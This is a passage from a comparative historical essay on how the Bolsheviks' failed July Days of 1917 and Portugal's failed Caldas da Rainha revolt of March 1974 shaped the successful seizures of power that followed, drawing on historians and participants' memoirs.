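While in hiding, Lenin decided that the party should drop its best-known demand, "All power to the soviets". In *On Slogans*, a pamphlet written in mid-July, Lenin (1917) argued that the slogan had been correct from 27 February to 4 July, when the workers and soldiers had weapons and nobody was coercing them. During that period, the soviets could have taken power without a fight, and parties could then have replaced one another peacefully inside them. After 4 July, he wrote, real power lay with a "military clique" that the moderate socialists were helping. A vote by the soviets to take power would change nothing, and asking them to do so would mislead the people. He compared the existing soviets to sheep brought to the slaughterhouse.

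Lenin expected soviets of a different kind to appear in a new revolution. Until then, he believed, only the workers, supported by the poor peasants, could overthrow the government, and they would have to use force. He did not want them to try immediately, because that would help their enemies. He thought war and economic collapse would bring about in months changes that would otherwise take years.

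The Sixth Congress adopted this line, though several prominent members warned that it could cut the workers off from the peasants. Lenin told a colleague that the factory committees might have to become the organs of insurrection. The party also spent August telling its supporters to stay off the streets. Trotsky thought the July rising had made people far more willing to listen to such warnings, which had often failed before.

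The lesson the Bolsheviks drew from July was partly wrong. Trotsky argues that if a military clique had held all the power since July, it would not have needed to stage a revolt in August. He concedes that the party congress exaggerated, and that workers and soldiers had kept a good deal of power in their factories, regiments and hidden stores of weapons. Lenin had written off the soviets, but six weeks later they organised the defence against Kornilov, and in October the party used one of them to take power.

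### The Kornilov affair

Soon after the July Days, Kerensky appointed General Lavr Kornilov commander-in-chief to restore discipline. In April, when Kornilov commanded the Petrograd military district, soldiers protesting against the government's foreign policy had ignored his order to return to barracks, then gone back when the Soviet's executive told them to. Like many other officers, he wanted to curb the soldiers' committees and restore commanders' authority. Kerensky negotiated with him over such measures during August, while the Germans captured Riga and came closer to the capital.

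Kerensky and Kornilov fell out after dealing through an intermediary, Vladimir Lvov, a former minister (not the prince who had headed the government until July). Lvov falsely presented himself to Kornilov as the prime minister's envoy, then brought Kerensky what sounded like an ultimatum. In a declaration of 27 August, quoted by Cliff, Kerensky said that Kornilov had demanded the surrender of all civil and military power. He dismissed Kornilov by telegram. Kornilov seems to have concluded that the Bolsheviks now controlled the government, and his troops kept advancing on Petrograd.

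Historians still dispute who was plotting against whom. Kerensky later described a right-wing conspiracy that had developed slowly and with cool calculation. Pipes thinks Kerensky invented the plot to make himself popular as the man who defeated it. Brian Taylor finds only weak evidence that Kornilov meant to impose a dictatorship, because Lvov was the only direct witness and three others contradicted him. For the Bolsheviks' recovery, it matters more that the soldiers believed in the plot and knew that Kerensky had been negotiating with Kornilov, whom he now called a traitor.

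Kerensky needed the left because he had almost no force of his own. The officers he would normally have relied on sympathised with Kornilov, and the garrison took its orders from the Soviet. On 28 August the soviets, the trade unions and the socialist parties formed a committee to organise the defence, and the Bolsheviks joined it as a small minority. Railway workers held up Kornilov's trains, and agitators persuaded many of his soldiers to desert. By 30 August the advance had collapsed without a battle.

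Lenin had prepared the party to join the defence against Kornilov. In *On Slogans* he had dismissed the idea that the workers might refuse, out of revenge, to help the moderate socialists against the right. But when a Bolshevik leader in Kiev called on the left to "forget all the old accounts", Lenin warned that the party should fight Kornilov without giving Kerensky any political support. Sukhanov, a critic of the party, wrote that it had shown "extraordinary tact and political wisdom" in joining the defence.

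To get that help, the government freed many of the Bolsheviks it had jailed, including Trotsky, and approved arming the party's supporters in factories and barracks. Both gains were limited, though accounts of the revolution often treat them as decisive. Some political prisoners were still in Petrograd's Kresty prison on 11 October, when they began a hunger strike. Rabinowitch reports that many of the Red Guards, the armed workers' units formed during the crisis, broke up afterwards, and that nobody tried to coordinate or train the units across the city until mid-October. Several Bolsheviks complained that month of serious shortages of arms and ammunition.

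The Bolsheviks' larger gain from Kornilov's revolt was political. According to Trotsky, they had told the soldiers' section of the Soviet two days before the revolt that the army was moving radical regiments out of the capital for counter-revolutionary reasons. The moderates had responded by passing a resolution that nobody should discuss Kornilov's military orders. Soldiers now had reason to think the Bolsheviks had been right. Voytinsky, the Menshevik who had welcomed the loyal troops in July, was by then the government's commissar on the Northern Front. He recalled that the average soldier saw the affair as a conspiracy against himself by the high command and Kerensky.

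In Rabinowitch's garrison essay, this loss of trust is the main effect of the affair. Officers could no longer get even routine duties done, and soldiers in many regiments carried out a second purge of their commanders. The Bolsheviks set up or enlarged party groups in units that had resisted them, including the Preobrazhensky and Izmailovsky Guards, whose men had helped end the July rising. Even the regiments that had done most to put down the rising passed resolutions for soviet power. According to Kowalski's *October Revolution*, the Bolsheviks gained their first majority in the Petrograd Soviet on 31 August and in the Moscow Soviet on 5 September. Trotsky became chairman of the Petrograd Soviet on 25 September, about three weeks after leaving prison.

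### Lenin changes his mind twice in September

The revival of the soviets made Lenin reconsider his July position. In *On Compromises*, written on 1 September, he offered the moderates a return to the party's "pre-July demand", under which the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries would form a government responsible to the soviets and the Bolsheviks would accept it. He thought such a government could take office peacefully, but perhaps only during the next few days or a week or two. Two days later he wondered in a postscript whether it was already too late, because the soviets' national executive had promised to support a new five-man cabinet under Kerensky.

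Trotsky insists that the offer was sincere, and adds that even the moderates' refusal helped the party by proving that they would never break with the liberals. Lenin did not drop the slogan "All power to the soviets" again after they refused. Once the Bolsheviks had majorities in the two main cities, it meant power to bodies that the party led, and Trotsky says it then stopped being a slogan of peaceful development.

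By mid-September, Lenin wanted an insurrection. In *The Bolsheviks Must Assume Power*, a letter of 12 September, Lenin (1917) gave the Bolshevik majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets as his main reason. Within two days he followed it with *Marxism and Insurrection*, which compares September with July. In that letter he doubted that the party's supporters would have fought for Petrograd in July, and argued that troops and the rest of the country would have attacked a Bolshevik government formed that month. He thought this danger had passed since Kornilov's revolt, after which he saw a revolutionary upsurge across the country.

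Lenin attributed the change in the situation since July mainly to the Kornilov revolt and the persecution of the party. His comparison does not depend on the party having practised in July. He came closest to a lesson in technique when he listed what insurgents should do: set up a headquarters, move reliable regiments to the key points, arrest the General Staff and the government, and occupy the telephone exchange and the Peter and Paul Fortress. In July the rebels had held the fortress but left the ministries alone. Lenin took the principle behind the list from Marx, who had called insurrection an art, and offered the details only as an illustration.

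Lenin's September letters calling for an uprising alarmed the Central Committee. Its minutes show that it voted to keep one copy of each letter and to prevent any movement into the streets. Nikolai Bukharin, a member of the committee, said in 1921 that it had resolved unanimously to burn them. Cliff, who admired Lenin, thinks the defeat in July had left the leaders too conservative and timid to change course. Rabinowitch disagrees and thinks a September uprising might well have been disastrous. Lenin apparently came to agree, but the only source for this is Stalin, who was on the committee that had rejected the letters.

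### The caution of the Military Organization

The Military Organization is the clearest case of learning from July. It had been the hardest part of the party to restrain before the rising, but by October the same leaders wanted to wait. In late May they had asked the Central Committee to authorise an armed march. Rabinowitch finds evidence that on 22 June, fearing they would lose the soldiers to the anarchists, they began planning their own uprising.

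On 10 October the Central Committee voted by ten to two to put an armed uprising "on the order of the day". Lenin had come out of hiding to argue for it, and he wrote the resolution, which set no date. Vladimir Nevsky, a leader of the Military Organization, later wrote that "the bitter experience" of July made its leaders delay and weigh their actions carefully. He and Podvoisky, who had run the improvised general staff in July, insisted on putting the uprising off for about two weeks. Nevsky also remembered having to restrain eager comrades who had no idea how difficult an insurrection was, a description that Rabinowitch says fitted Lenin best of all.

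Nevsky published these recollections in 1922, after the delay had turned out well, but the minutes of a meeting on 15 October support them. He told the party's Petersburg Committee that day, as quoted by Cliff, that the Military Organization had "suddenly begun to move to the right". He called the resolution of 10 October premature because nobody had prepared the provinces, and peasants in several of them had said they would withhold bread if there were a rising. The party had also not secured the railway workers or the Fifth Army on the Northern Front. July had exposed these weaknesses, when railwaymen carried the front-line troops who came to put the rising down.

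Nevsky's report is good evidence that the Military Organization had learned something from July, but there is little sign that the party corrected these faults in the nine days before it took power. According to Rabinowitch's garrison essay, the Bolsheviks were not much closer to starting an uprising on 18 October than they had been on the 10th. They also had not regained control of the units that had marched in July.

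The July defeat was not the only reason some Bolsheviks were cautious in October. Kamenev and Zinoviev, the two who voted against Lenin on 10 October, warned that a party-led rising would end in a much worse disaster than July. But Kamenev had also opposed the armed march in June, and he had never accepted that Russia was ready for a socialist revolution. Many lower-level leaders supported an early seizure of power in principle and doubted only that enough people would turn out. Of 19 district representatives who reported on 15 October, eight described the masses as ready to fight, about six found the mood unclear, and five said people had no wish to come out. One speaker had seen widespread drunkenness at Kronstadt, even among Bolsheviks. The next day Moisei Volodarsky, the Petersburg Committee's best agitator, reported that his daily appeals met with bewilderment.

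Lenin lost several opportunities because of this caution. He had hoped that a congress of northern soviets, which met in Petrograd from 11 to 13 October, would declare itself the government. Conditions looked good, as 51 of the 94 delegates were Bolsheviks and 24 were Left Socialist Revolutionaries, the radical wing of the Socialist Revolutionary party. Some delegates expected the signal to rise at any minute. But the Left Socialist Revolutionaries opposed an early rising, the Bolshevik leadership hesitated, and the congress ended with a fairly restrained resolution. At three Bolshevik meetings around the same time, most of those present voted against seizing power before the national Congress of Soviets, according to Alexander Shotman, who attended them.

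The Second Congress of Soviets was due to open on 20 October. On the 18th the soviets' national executive, which the moderates still controlled, postponed it until the 25th, unintentionally giving the Bolsheviks five more days. Without the postponement, the congress would have opened on the day the body that directed the seizure of power began work. Trotsky thought the months since spring had strengthened the "inhibitory centres" of leaders and followers alike, and that steady success in agitation had got them used to waiting. Waiting was also risky, because several reports in mid-October described the revolutionary mood as falling. The delay helped the Bolsheviks largely because Kerensky then started a new quarrel with the garrison.

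### Taking power in the Soviet's name

On 5 October Kerensky told the commander of the Petrograd district to prepare his troops for transfer to the front. The Germans were advancing along the Baltic, but the general commanding the Northern Front did not expect an early attack on the capital, and Rabinowitch believes the government saw the threat as a good excuse to get rid of unruly regiments. The machine-gunners had risen in July over a similar order. This time virtually every major regiment that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July declared its lack of confidence in the government. The Cossacks and the troops brought from the front after the July Days either stayed neutral or sided with the Soviet.

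The Bolsheviks presented the transfer of regiments out of Petrograd as a second Kornilov plot. On 11 October their main newspaper reminded soldiers that Kornilov, too, had asked for regiments to leave the city on grounds of strategic necessity. The government tried to use front-line troops, who resented the men in the rear, to shame the garrison, but the garrison's delegates avoided a direct rebuke at a meeting in Pskov on 17 October.

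The Bolsheviks took power through a committee that a Menshevik, Mark Broido, had proposed. On 10 October he asked the Soviet's executive to create a body that would examine the city's security and draw up a defence plan the soldiers could trust. The Bolsheviks turned this body into the Military Revolutionary Committee, which was formed on 16 October with about 66 members. They chose a young Left Socialist Revolutionary, Pavel Lazimir, as its first chairman so that the committee would not look like a party organ. In practice Trotsky and the leaders of the Military Organization controlled it.

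From 20 October the committee replaced the government's commissars in regiments and arms depots with its own. Many were young Bolshevik officers recently released from prison, where the government had held them since July. The next day the committee demanded the right to approve all orders to the troops. The district commander refused, and almost the entire garrison then agreed to treat any order without the committee's signature as invalid. The Soviet had claimed much the same power over the garrison in April, but the moderates who controlled the Soviet until September supported the government and seldom used that power.

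Trotsky considered the outcome of the uprising "three-fourths, if not nine-tenths" settled by 23 October. Early on the 24th Kerensky closed two Bolshevik newspapers, as the authorities had done in July. The Military Revolutionary Committee sent soldiers to reopen them and described this as defending the revolution. Over the next 24 hours its forces occupied the telephone exchange, the post office, the state bank, the railway stations and the main bridges. On the evening of the 25th they took the Winter Palace, where the ministers were meeting, as the Congress of Soviets opened.

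It mattered a great deal whether the Bolsheviks acted in the name of the Soviet or of the party. In mid-October a district organiser told a party meeting that the masses in his area would come out if the Soviet asked them, but that few would do so for the party. A trade unionist said that workers would resist an attack by the counter-revolution but would not launch one themselves. Nikolai Krylenko, another leader of the Military Organization, told the Central Committee that the garrison dispute was the right issue on which to fight. Rabinowitch contrasts this patience with the party's confused behaviour in July. But the speakers were describing the mood at the time, and they had seen the defence against Kornilov succeed. They had learned in July that marching on the Soviet to demand that it take power could fail, and in late August that thousands of people would turn out to protect it.

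Boris Kamkov, a leader of the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, argued that the Congress of Soviets could have removed the discredited cabinet smoothly, whereas seizing power beforehand would look like the act of one party and make civil war unavoidable. Trotsky and those who agreed with him wanted the congress to legitimise the new government, but Lenin pressed until the last day for the Bolsheviks to act first. The historian Robert Daniels, whose view Rabinowitch finds persuasive, thinks the fighting of 24 and 25 October mattered mainly because it broke the Bolsheviks' remaining ties with the moderates. That left Lenin free to form a government of Bolsheviks alone.

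### Why the second attempt succeeded

Rabinowitch argues in his book that the Bolsheviks' programme matched what workers and soldiers were asking for, at a time when every other major party had lost credibility with them. He gives the party's flexibility and sensitivity to popular moods at least as much weight as its discipline, though he finds it almost impossible to imagine a Bolshevik victory without Lenin. In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), he rejects two other accounts of October. Soviet historians presented it as a popular armed uprising and the legitimate expression of the masses' will, while many Western historians have seen it as an accident or, more often, a skilful coup without much popular support.

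Much of the testimony about how the party learned comes from the winners, including Nevsky and Trotsky. The minutes from October are better evidence because the speakers did not yet know the outcome, and they described a divided and badly prepared organisation. In some respects the party was weaker than in July, when it had strong support in the machine-gun regiment and hundreds of thousands of people were already on the streets.

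The government was much weaker by October than it had been in July. In July it could find regiments that would stay neutral for two days and then defend it, and it could call in others from the front, but by October it had almost no troops it could rely on. Rabinowitch thinks that a few disciplined, well-armed units might have been enough to stop the Bolsheviks, and that the garrison helped them mainly by refusing to fight for the government. Taylor, in *The Army and the Revolution, 1917*, likewise judges that the Bolsheviks would have failed against concerted resistance from the army. Kerensky's own decisions caused some of this collapse. He kept up the war, appointed Kornilov and then publicly broke with him, and in October repeated the troop transfers that had set off the July rising.

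The government would neither end the war nor hand over the landowners' estates, and by autumn peasants were seizing land themselves. Lenin (1921), in *Letter to the Central Committee, The Moscow And Petrograd Committees*, written on 1 October 1917, cited the growing peasant movement as a reason to act at once. In September he had already treated Chernov's resignation as a sign that the peasants would never get land from the Socialist Revolutionaries. These grievances explain why support moved towards the Bolsheviks across the country, but they had existed in July too, so they cannot by themselves explain why regiments that had rescued the government in July abandoned it in October.

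Without the July Days, the Bolsheviks would probably still have gained support before October, because they already had a majority in the workers' section of the Petrograd Soviet and the offensive was failing regardless. They would also have kept their newspapers and their junior leaders in the garrison. But the rising helped Kerensky become prime minister and Kornilov commander-in-chief, and it made the Military Organization wary of acting alone. Without that experience, the Military Organization might have tried its own rising later in the summer, when the army would probably still have been strong enough to crush it. The right would probably have called for order in any case, because the liberal ministers had resigned the day before the July rising and the front was about to collapse.

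Without the Kornilov revolt, a Bolshevik attempt to seize power in October would have been much more likely to fail as the July uprising had. The party was recovering before the revolt, and it might well have won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet that autumn without it. Some further crisis over the war or the garrison was also likely. But the regiments that had stood aside or turned against the Bolsheviks in July would have had less reason to distrust their officers. The claim that a second plot was under way, which won over the garrison in October, would also have been less believable without a first. Lenin wrote in September that if the Bolsheviks had taken power before the Kornilov revolt, the army would have marched on Petrograd.

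## The Caldas da Rainha revolt and the success of 25 April 1974

The Portuguese officers seized power forty days after the Caldas da Rainha revolt failed, and the government, the war and most of the conspirators stayed the same in between. This makes it easier to see how the failed revolt affected the people who tried next than in the Russian case. The Bolsheviks took power 111 days after their defeat, and a general's failed revolt changed Russian politics in that time. However, the Portuguese officers had already voted at Cascais to prepare a coup before the Caldas revolt.

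### The war and the captains

By 1974 Portugal had about 150,000 conscripts under arms, most of them fighting independence movements in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique. Pimentel gives an official count of 8,290 military deaths, about half of them in combat, and says defence took a third of the state budget on average during the war years. The army was also short of career officers. According to Mailer's *Portugal* (2005), the military academies were admitting a quarter as many cadets by 1972–73 as in 1958, so the captains they had already trained served repeated tours in Africa.

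In July 1973 the government tried to fill the gap with a decree that let officers who had entered the army as conscripts join the permanent corps after one academic year and six months of practical training. The decree also changed how the army counted these officers' seniority. Career officers, who had spent four years at the academy, thought the change threatened their own rights. A second decree in August protected majors and colonels but not captains.

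The dispute divided the officers into "pure" career men and "spurious" former conscripts. Captain Virgílio Varela, who would prepare the Caldas regiment to march, was a former conscript. According to the historian Joana de Matos Tornada's chapter in *Portugal 1974*, edited by Martins, he became a lieutenant in 1964, but the army ignored his earlier service after he attended the academy, and he did not fully regain the rank until December 1970. He had campaigned on the issue since 1968, so the July decree gave him what he wanted.

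The career captains organised against it. On 9 September 136 officers met at a farm in the Alentejo, in southern Portugal, and signed a petition to Caetano. In a 2014 interview reproduced by historiadentro.pt, Vasco Lourenço, a captain who ran the movement's operations and security, said the officers openly admitted meeting and told anyone who asked that they were discussing the prestige of the armed forces. In October, he said, they began handing their committee signed but undated letters of resignation. By his count the committee held 700, enough to paralyse the army even if half the signatories lost their nerve.

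The government also tried to satisfy the officers with a measure on military pay. The Comissão Comemorativa 50 Anos 25 de Abril (2024), the state body for the anniversary, judges that it came too late because the war was replacing career complaints as the movement's main concern. According to Lourenço, Caetano said the captains were too young to let themselves be bought.

The leaders later played down the career complaints. Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho told Tornada in 2007 that the movement had never been against the former conscripts, only against the regime. That may have been true of Otelo, but most of his colleagues took longer to turn against the regime. According to Pimentel, 173 officers at the Óbidos meeting on 1 December 1973 voted to continue legal protest and only 11 voted for a coup. If those figures are correct, Mailer is wrong to date the decision for a coup to this meeting.

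### From Cascais to the dismissal of the generals

General Spínola had commanded in Guinea and became deputy chief of the general staff in January 1974. On 22 February he published *Portugal e o Futuro*, which proposed a referendum in the colonies and a federation under Portuguese leadership. Many captains did not share his federal ideas, but the book helped them overcome their reluctance to oppose the war. The book also divided the captains, because Spínola's followers now thought the movement needed no programme of its own.

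The argument reached its critical point at a meeting in Cascais on 5 March. According to *O Caminho da Liberdade* (Carreiras, Lourenço and Rezola, 2024), a brochure for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, about 200 officers attended, representing more than 600. The organisers had told them each to go to one of 18 cafés in Lisbon, where a contact would direct them to a building in the city. Shortly before the meeting, Lourenço and Otelo went round the cafés and gave the contacts a different address, an architect's studio in Cascais. The rooms were so crowded that some officers feared the floor would give way.

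Lourenço recalls that nobody at the meeting spoke against a coup. The Spinolists argued that Spínola would say what to do and the others should follow him. Those present instead chose General Francisco da Costa Gomes, the chief of the general staff, over Spínola as their preferred leader by about four to one, and decided that both generals would have to accept the movement's programme. Around 110 officers signed a document calling for a political solution in Africa. Most of the Air Force pilots left the movement over the colonial question.

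Two days later a declaration of "entire fidelity" to Spínola began circulating from Porto for signature. Lourenço says the Spinolists circulated it without the coordinating committee's knowledge. The declaration also pledged the same loyalty to Costa Gomes, so it was not quite the factional manifesto he describes.

The government probably knew what the meeting had decided. On 9 March it ordered Lourenço and two other captains to the Atlantic islands and a fourth to Bragança, in the far north-east. The movement planned to "kidnap" the three officers being sent to the islands before they could leave. Naval officers woke the navy minister after three in the morning to warn him of trouble, and the government put the armed forces on an alert that Lourenço says was the first of its kind since a barracks attack in 1962. The captains hid for a time, then gave themselves up after deciding that the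 panic had shown how weak the government was. Lourenço spent six days in the military prison at Trafaria before the army flew him to the Azores on 15 March.

Younger officers mocked the senior men who attended the loyalty ceremony at the São Bento palace on 14 March as the "rheumatic brigade". Costa Gomes and Spínola, the two generals the movement had chosen to lead the country after a coup, stayed away, and the government dismissed both the next day. In the same week, it also removed the movement's head of operations.

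### The night of 15 March and the morning after

In January 1975 Otelo told the newspaper Expresso how the attempt came about, in an account that Mailer quotes. On 12 March Otelo called on Spínola, who told him that the dismissals were coming. Otelo and four other officers, including Majors Manuel Monge and Casanova and Lieutenant-Colonel Amadeu Garcia dos Santos, drew up a plan for five units to move the following night. On the 13th they decided the plan was impossible and postponed it. The other units put their weapons away, but the Caldas regiment stayed armed. Casanova asked its officers to wait until Monday the 18th for a new plan.

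They did not wait. On the evening of Friday 15 March, Otelo, Monge, Casanova and Captain Marques Ramos met again and heard that several units were impatient, and that officers at Lamego, a garrison town in the north, had a unit armed and ready to go. Otelo remembered great enthusiasm, "especially Major Monje". The group broke up at half past nine with no way to contact one another afterwards.

Monge spent the night telephoning units to find out which would march on Lisbon. Only Caldas did. Some time before dawn he went to Casanova's house, woke him and asked for help turning the Caldas troops back, because they were completely isolated. Meanwhile Otelo drove past Monge's home and saw three cars of DGS agents outside. He went on to Encarnação, on the north-eastern edge of the capital, where Monge was supposed to meet the arriving columns, and found only police. At about seven he watched troops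 from the 5th Caçadores, a light infantry battalion, and the 7th Cavalry Regiment arrive to stop the rising. He returned to the city and learned that Monge and Casanova were under arrest.

No one with authority over the movement ordered the regiment out. Spínola later said that the coup had happened without him. Otelo named Varela as the officer who got the regiment ready. Tornada interviewed several of the main participants for her 2009 book on the revolt. In his review of the book in *Recensões*, Vigário writes that the 200 men at Caldas moved because the Lamego officers had been hasty, and because some of them thought a single company could bring down a fragile regime. But Lamego never marched, so the officers at Caldas seem to have joined a rising that had not started.

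The other units stayed in barracks for much the same reason. The men now phoning their officers had told them to stand down on 13 March, and the officers had no new plan or agreed signal. Any unit that left first risked being alone, as the Caldas column was, which is why some scholars treat coups as a coordination problem. Many of the officers who refused to move in March were not loyal to Caetano.

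Exactly where the column stopped is uncertain. *Aliar à luta antifascista os patriotas das forças armadas* (1974), in the underground Communist newspaper *Avante!*, said the column had reached "the gates of Lisbon" and not merely Alverca, a town further up the Tagus. Otelo's account fits this, since he saw the government's troops take up position on the edge of the city. *Avante!* also reported that other troops had fraternised with the column and that the Air Force had refused to bomb it. These claims need better support, because the newspaper wanted to show the regime crumbling and wrongly listed Monge among officers arrested days before the revolt.

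On 13 March, 130 naval officers met and declared "active neutrality" towards any future military movement, according to an account by one of them held by the Centro de Documentação 25 de Abril, an archive in Coimbra. Three days later the commander of a naval training unit at Vila Franca de Xira, on the road into Lisbon, received an order to intercept the column from Caldas da Rainha, and the officers had to decide whether their neutrality allowed them to obey it.

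The revolt ended the same day. Tornada's book reproduces a list of conscript sergeants and corporals sent from Caldas to the Santa Margarida camp on 16 March. Avante! counted about 200 soldiers and officers arrested, deported or transferred, close to the number in custody by 18 March.

### A Spinolist bid, or a trap for the Spinolists

Historians who see the revolt as a Spinolist bid to take over the movement can point to its timing. The Spinolists had lost at Cascais eleven days earlier, and the government had just dismissed their general. Lourenço, who takes this view, writes in the anniversary brochure that the Spinolists left Cascais badly beaten, tried to recover with the declaration of loyalty and ended up forcing a coup attempt, which they bungled by doing everything at the last minute.

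In the interview ten years earlier, Lourenço had explained the revolt differently. The first cause he gave was the need to free him and the other captains from prison, because the movement had agreed in October 1973 to respond to any reprisal. The second was anger at the ceremony and the dismissals. The whole movement shared these motives. The two accounts are compatible if the Spinolists acted first on a promise that everyone had made, but the later one puts all the blame on a faction that Lourenço had opposed for most of the intervening years.

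The evidence is weak for the opposite reading, that someone deliberately manoeuvred the Spinolists into a hopeless march to get rid of them. That reading does fit the result, since several of them were in prison when the MFA wrote its final programme, while Otelo, who had helped plan the postponed coup, was free and in charge of the next one. But on Otelo's account, the organisers tried to hold the Caldas regiment back on the 13th and to recall it on the 16th. The movement declared its full solidarity with the marchers in a manifesto of 18 March, and on 25 April it sent a cavalry unit to free them. Otelo is not a neutral witness, but to set such a trap he would have needed to mislead Monge, who went to prison for the march.

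In his review, Vigário reads Tornada as showing that the revolt owed more to emotions and ideas than to any individual's political strategy. This simpler explanation also fits what the officers did that night better than either conspiracy theory does. Someone trying to seize the leadership of the movement would have wanted more than one regiment, and a trap would have needed someone to tell the Caldas regiment to go.

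If anyone did hope to shut Spínola out, they failed. He accepted Caetano's surrender on 25 April, and Mailer counts five of his allies and two members of the captains' movement on the junta that took power. The balance between the factions was still unsettled that evening, according to participants quoted in Notícias ao Minuto's *25th of April. The odds of the coup and why the 25th*. Spínola told the newly freed men of the 16 March revolt that they had played a remarkable role and ordered an aide to take their names for promotion. Lieutenant-Colonel Fisher Lopes Pires replied, "Nobody is promoted here, my general."

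### Why the government stopped at the marchers

After 16 March the government probably knew, from what it had heard of the Cascais meeting, that the conspiracy was much larger than the group it had arrested. It also had earlier clues. On 28 November 1973 the DGS tapped a call between captains in Lisbon and Leiria in which one gave the other a contact on the movement's coordinating committee. In January it overheard a colonel in Porto hint at a coup.

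Pimentel attributes the DGS's failure to follow these up mainly to habit, as it had spent decades hunting communists and supporters of African independence. Álvaro Pereira de Carvalho, who ran its intelligence service, later said he had opposed watching the military because his men worked "side by side" with them in Africa and spying on them at home would have ruined that cooperation. Ernesto Melo Antunes, the main author of the MFA's programme, thought the police struggled to imagine that the army officers running the regime's war would try to overthrow the regime.

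Pereira de Carvalho had a reason to present inaction as loyalty, and the police were not always so restrained. Their agents were outside Monge's house within hours of the start of the Caldas revolt, and Captain Fernando Salgueiro Maia, who led a column on 25 April, told Mailer's source that they had watched him closely in the two days before it. The DGS seems to have been willing to act against officers who had already rebelled, or to follow a few of them, but it did not try to work out who else belonged to the movement.

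Part of the DGS may also have sympathised with the plotters. Pimentel reports that some of its officers were on good terms with the Spinolists and hoped to use a coup to reform the regime. Pereira de Carvalho said one inspector in Guinea was more devoted to Spínola than to his own service. The director, Major Silva Pais, claimed at different times that the DGS had been in on the coup and that nobody had expected it, so his evidence is worth very little.

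Pereira de Carvalho also complained that an order from the defence minister had turned the police's attention to a coup by the far right. There had been a real plot of this kind. In December 1973 a colonel approached the captains on behalf of General Kaúlza de Arriaga and three other generals who wanted a harder line on the war. The captains stalled by asking for a political programme, and on 17 December Lieutenant-Colonel Carlos Fabião told a lecture hall full of majors that four generals were preparing a coup. This largely ended the plot, so the police were still watching for a threat that the captains had removed.

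In his broadcast talk of 28 March, Caetano blamed the revolt on the "thoughtlessness and perhaps naivety of some officers". Avante!, which quoted the remark to attack it, said he was trying to calm his own supporters, and he would have had reason to sound relaxed even if he was frightened. But Otelo also believed that the regime was convinced it had beaten a Spinolist manoeuvre, and that this gave the MFA "peace of mind". If ministers did think they had beaten one, dismissing Spínola and jailing his followers would have looked like a complete response.

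A wider purge would have been damaging whatever the government believed, because it needed captains to command companies in Africa and hundreds of them had signed resignation letters. When 51 officers in Guinea signed a collective protest in 1973, Lourenço says, the authorities found that punishing them would mean punishing 200 or 300 more. After Caldas, the army again relied on moving suspects to other units.

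The transfers helped the movement to spread. Mailer writes that they carried the officers' ideas to new areas, and Lourenço said the government had "scattered the bees". He gave the example of Estremoz, near the Spanish border, where the captains of the cavalry regiment were former conscripts who had been on the other side of the 1973 dispute. After 16 March the army posted Major Miquelina Simões, a member of the coordinating committee, to Estremoz, and Lourenço credited him with bringing the regiment firmly into the movement. On 25 April the regiment reached the square where Caetano was under siege, and within ten minutes the brigadier leading the government's troops had left.

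Mailer says that torture followed the March arrests, but he names no cases. Otelo's recollections suggest that the DGS had not yet turned to the military prisoners. He told a meeting on 24 March that it was busy rounding up communists and Maoists before May Day, and would then start "pulling the strings" on the officers in prison. He thought this would finish the movement, so the arrests gave the officers who were still free a deadline.

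### The March attempt and the April plan

Otelo had taken over operations from Lourenço and wrote the plan for the second attempt. The table compares the two attempts, which differed greatly. The April entries come mostly from a guide to the sites of the coup by the Câmara Municipal de Lisboa, the city council, and the March entries from Otelo's 1975 account.

| | 15–16 March | 24–25 April |
|---|---|---|
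| Secrecy | Impatient units knew of a plan for days; DGS cars waited outside an organiser's house | Very few officers knew the timing; Salgueiro Maia received his orders two days ahead |
| Communications | Monge rang round the barracks; Otelo could not reach him | Signals troops ran a secret telephone line to the command post and tapped the regime's calls |
| Signal to start | None after the postponement of the 13th | Two songs on the radio, at 22:55 and 00:20 |
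| Targets | One column heading for Lisbon | Army headquarters, television, two radio stations and the airport, all reported taken between 03:15 and 04:30 |
| Command post | None; the organisers parted at 21:30 | Seven officers in a prefabricated building at the engineers' barracks in Pontinha, from 22:00 |
| Date | A Friday night, before the new plan was ready | A Thursday, in a week Otelo had picked a month earlier |

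A Lisbon station played the first song, "E Depois do Adeus", to mark the start of the operation. The second, "Grândola, Vila Morena", confirmed it. The plotters chose Rádio Renascença for the second song because it broadcast nationwide. A unit in the north no longer had to phone Lisbon to ask whether others were moving, and nobody could wrongly believe that the rising had begun, as the officers at Caldas apparently had.

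Otelo wanted the coup to fall on a weekday because soldiers went home at weekends, leaving the barracks empty. The Caldas regiment had set out in the early hours of a Saturday, which may have given him the idea, though he does not say so. A NATO fleet was due to move in the Tagus on the morning of the 25th. Vítor Crespo, the naval officer in the command post, recalled that the captains thought the fleet was unlikely to interfere and hoped its presence would deter Spain, which had a military pact with the dictatorship, from intervening.

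### What the plotters wrote down in March

Some of the improvements in the table were under way before the revolt at Caldas on 16 March, so its failure does not explain all of them. On 2 March the committee told officers in Africa that it had lost the use of the telex and needed another way to reach them by telephone. The precautions at the Cascais meeting were the strictest the movement had taken. In its communiqué afterwards, reprinted by Carreiras and colleagues, the movement introduced a new chain of liaison officers, told recipients to tear up any papers they did not need, and reported that the meeting had approved a commission to study the forces available and guard against reprisals.

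An instruction from the same weeks shows that the committee had not planned to take power that weekend. At nine in the morning on the 17th, officers in each unit were to collect signatures for the Cascais document, ask their commander for a meeting and request that he forward the document through the normal hierarchy. The movement was still planning a protest. This makes its change of method after Caldas look sharper, because it gave up a plan to announce itself to every commanding officer in the country.

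The best evidence of a lesson drawn at the time is the manifesto that the movement issued on 18 March, two days after the revolt. According to Mailer's summary, the movement described the Caldas troops as excessively hasty, called for caution and told supporters to be ready and wait for the appropriate signal. The officers followed this advice in April. Mailer also reports that they then decided to write no more communiqués, which may help explain why there are so few documents from the following weeks.

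The other links between March and April come from memories recorded later. Lourenço said that Otelo drew "extremely useful" conclusions from the failure and used them in the new plan, but Lourenço was in the Azores while Otelo wrote it. Garcia dos Santos remembered a classic operation with a written order, timings, codes and passwords. He does not say that Caldas was the reason, and a professional soldier would already have known how to write an operations order. He and Otelo had worked together on the plan for five units that they abandoned on 13 March, and they knew before Caldas that a handful of regiments was not enough.

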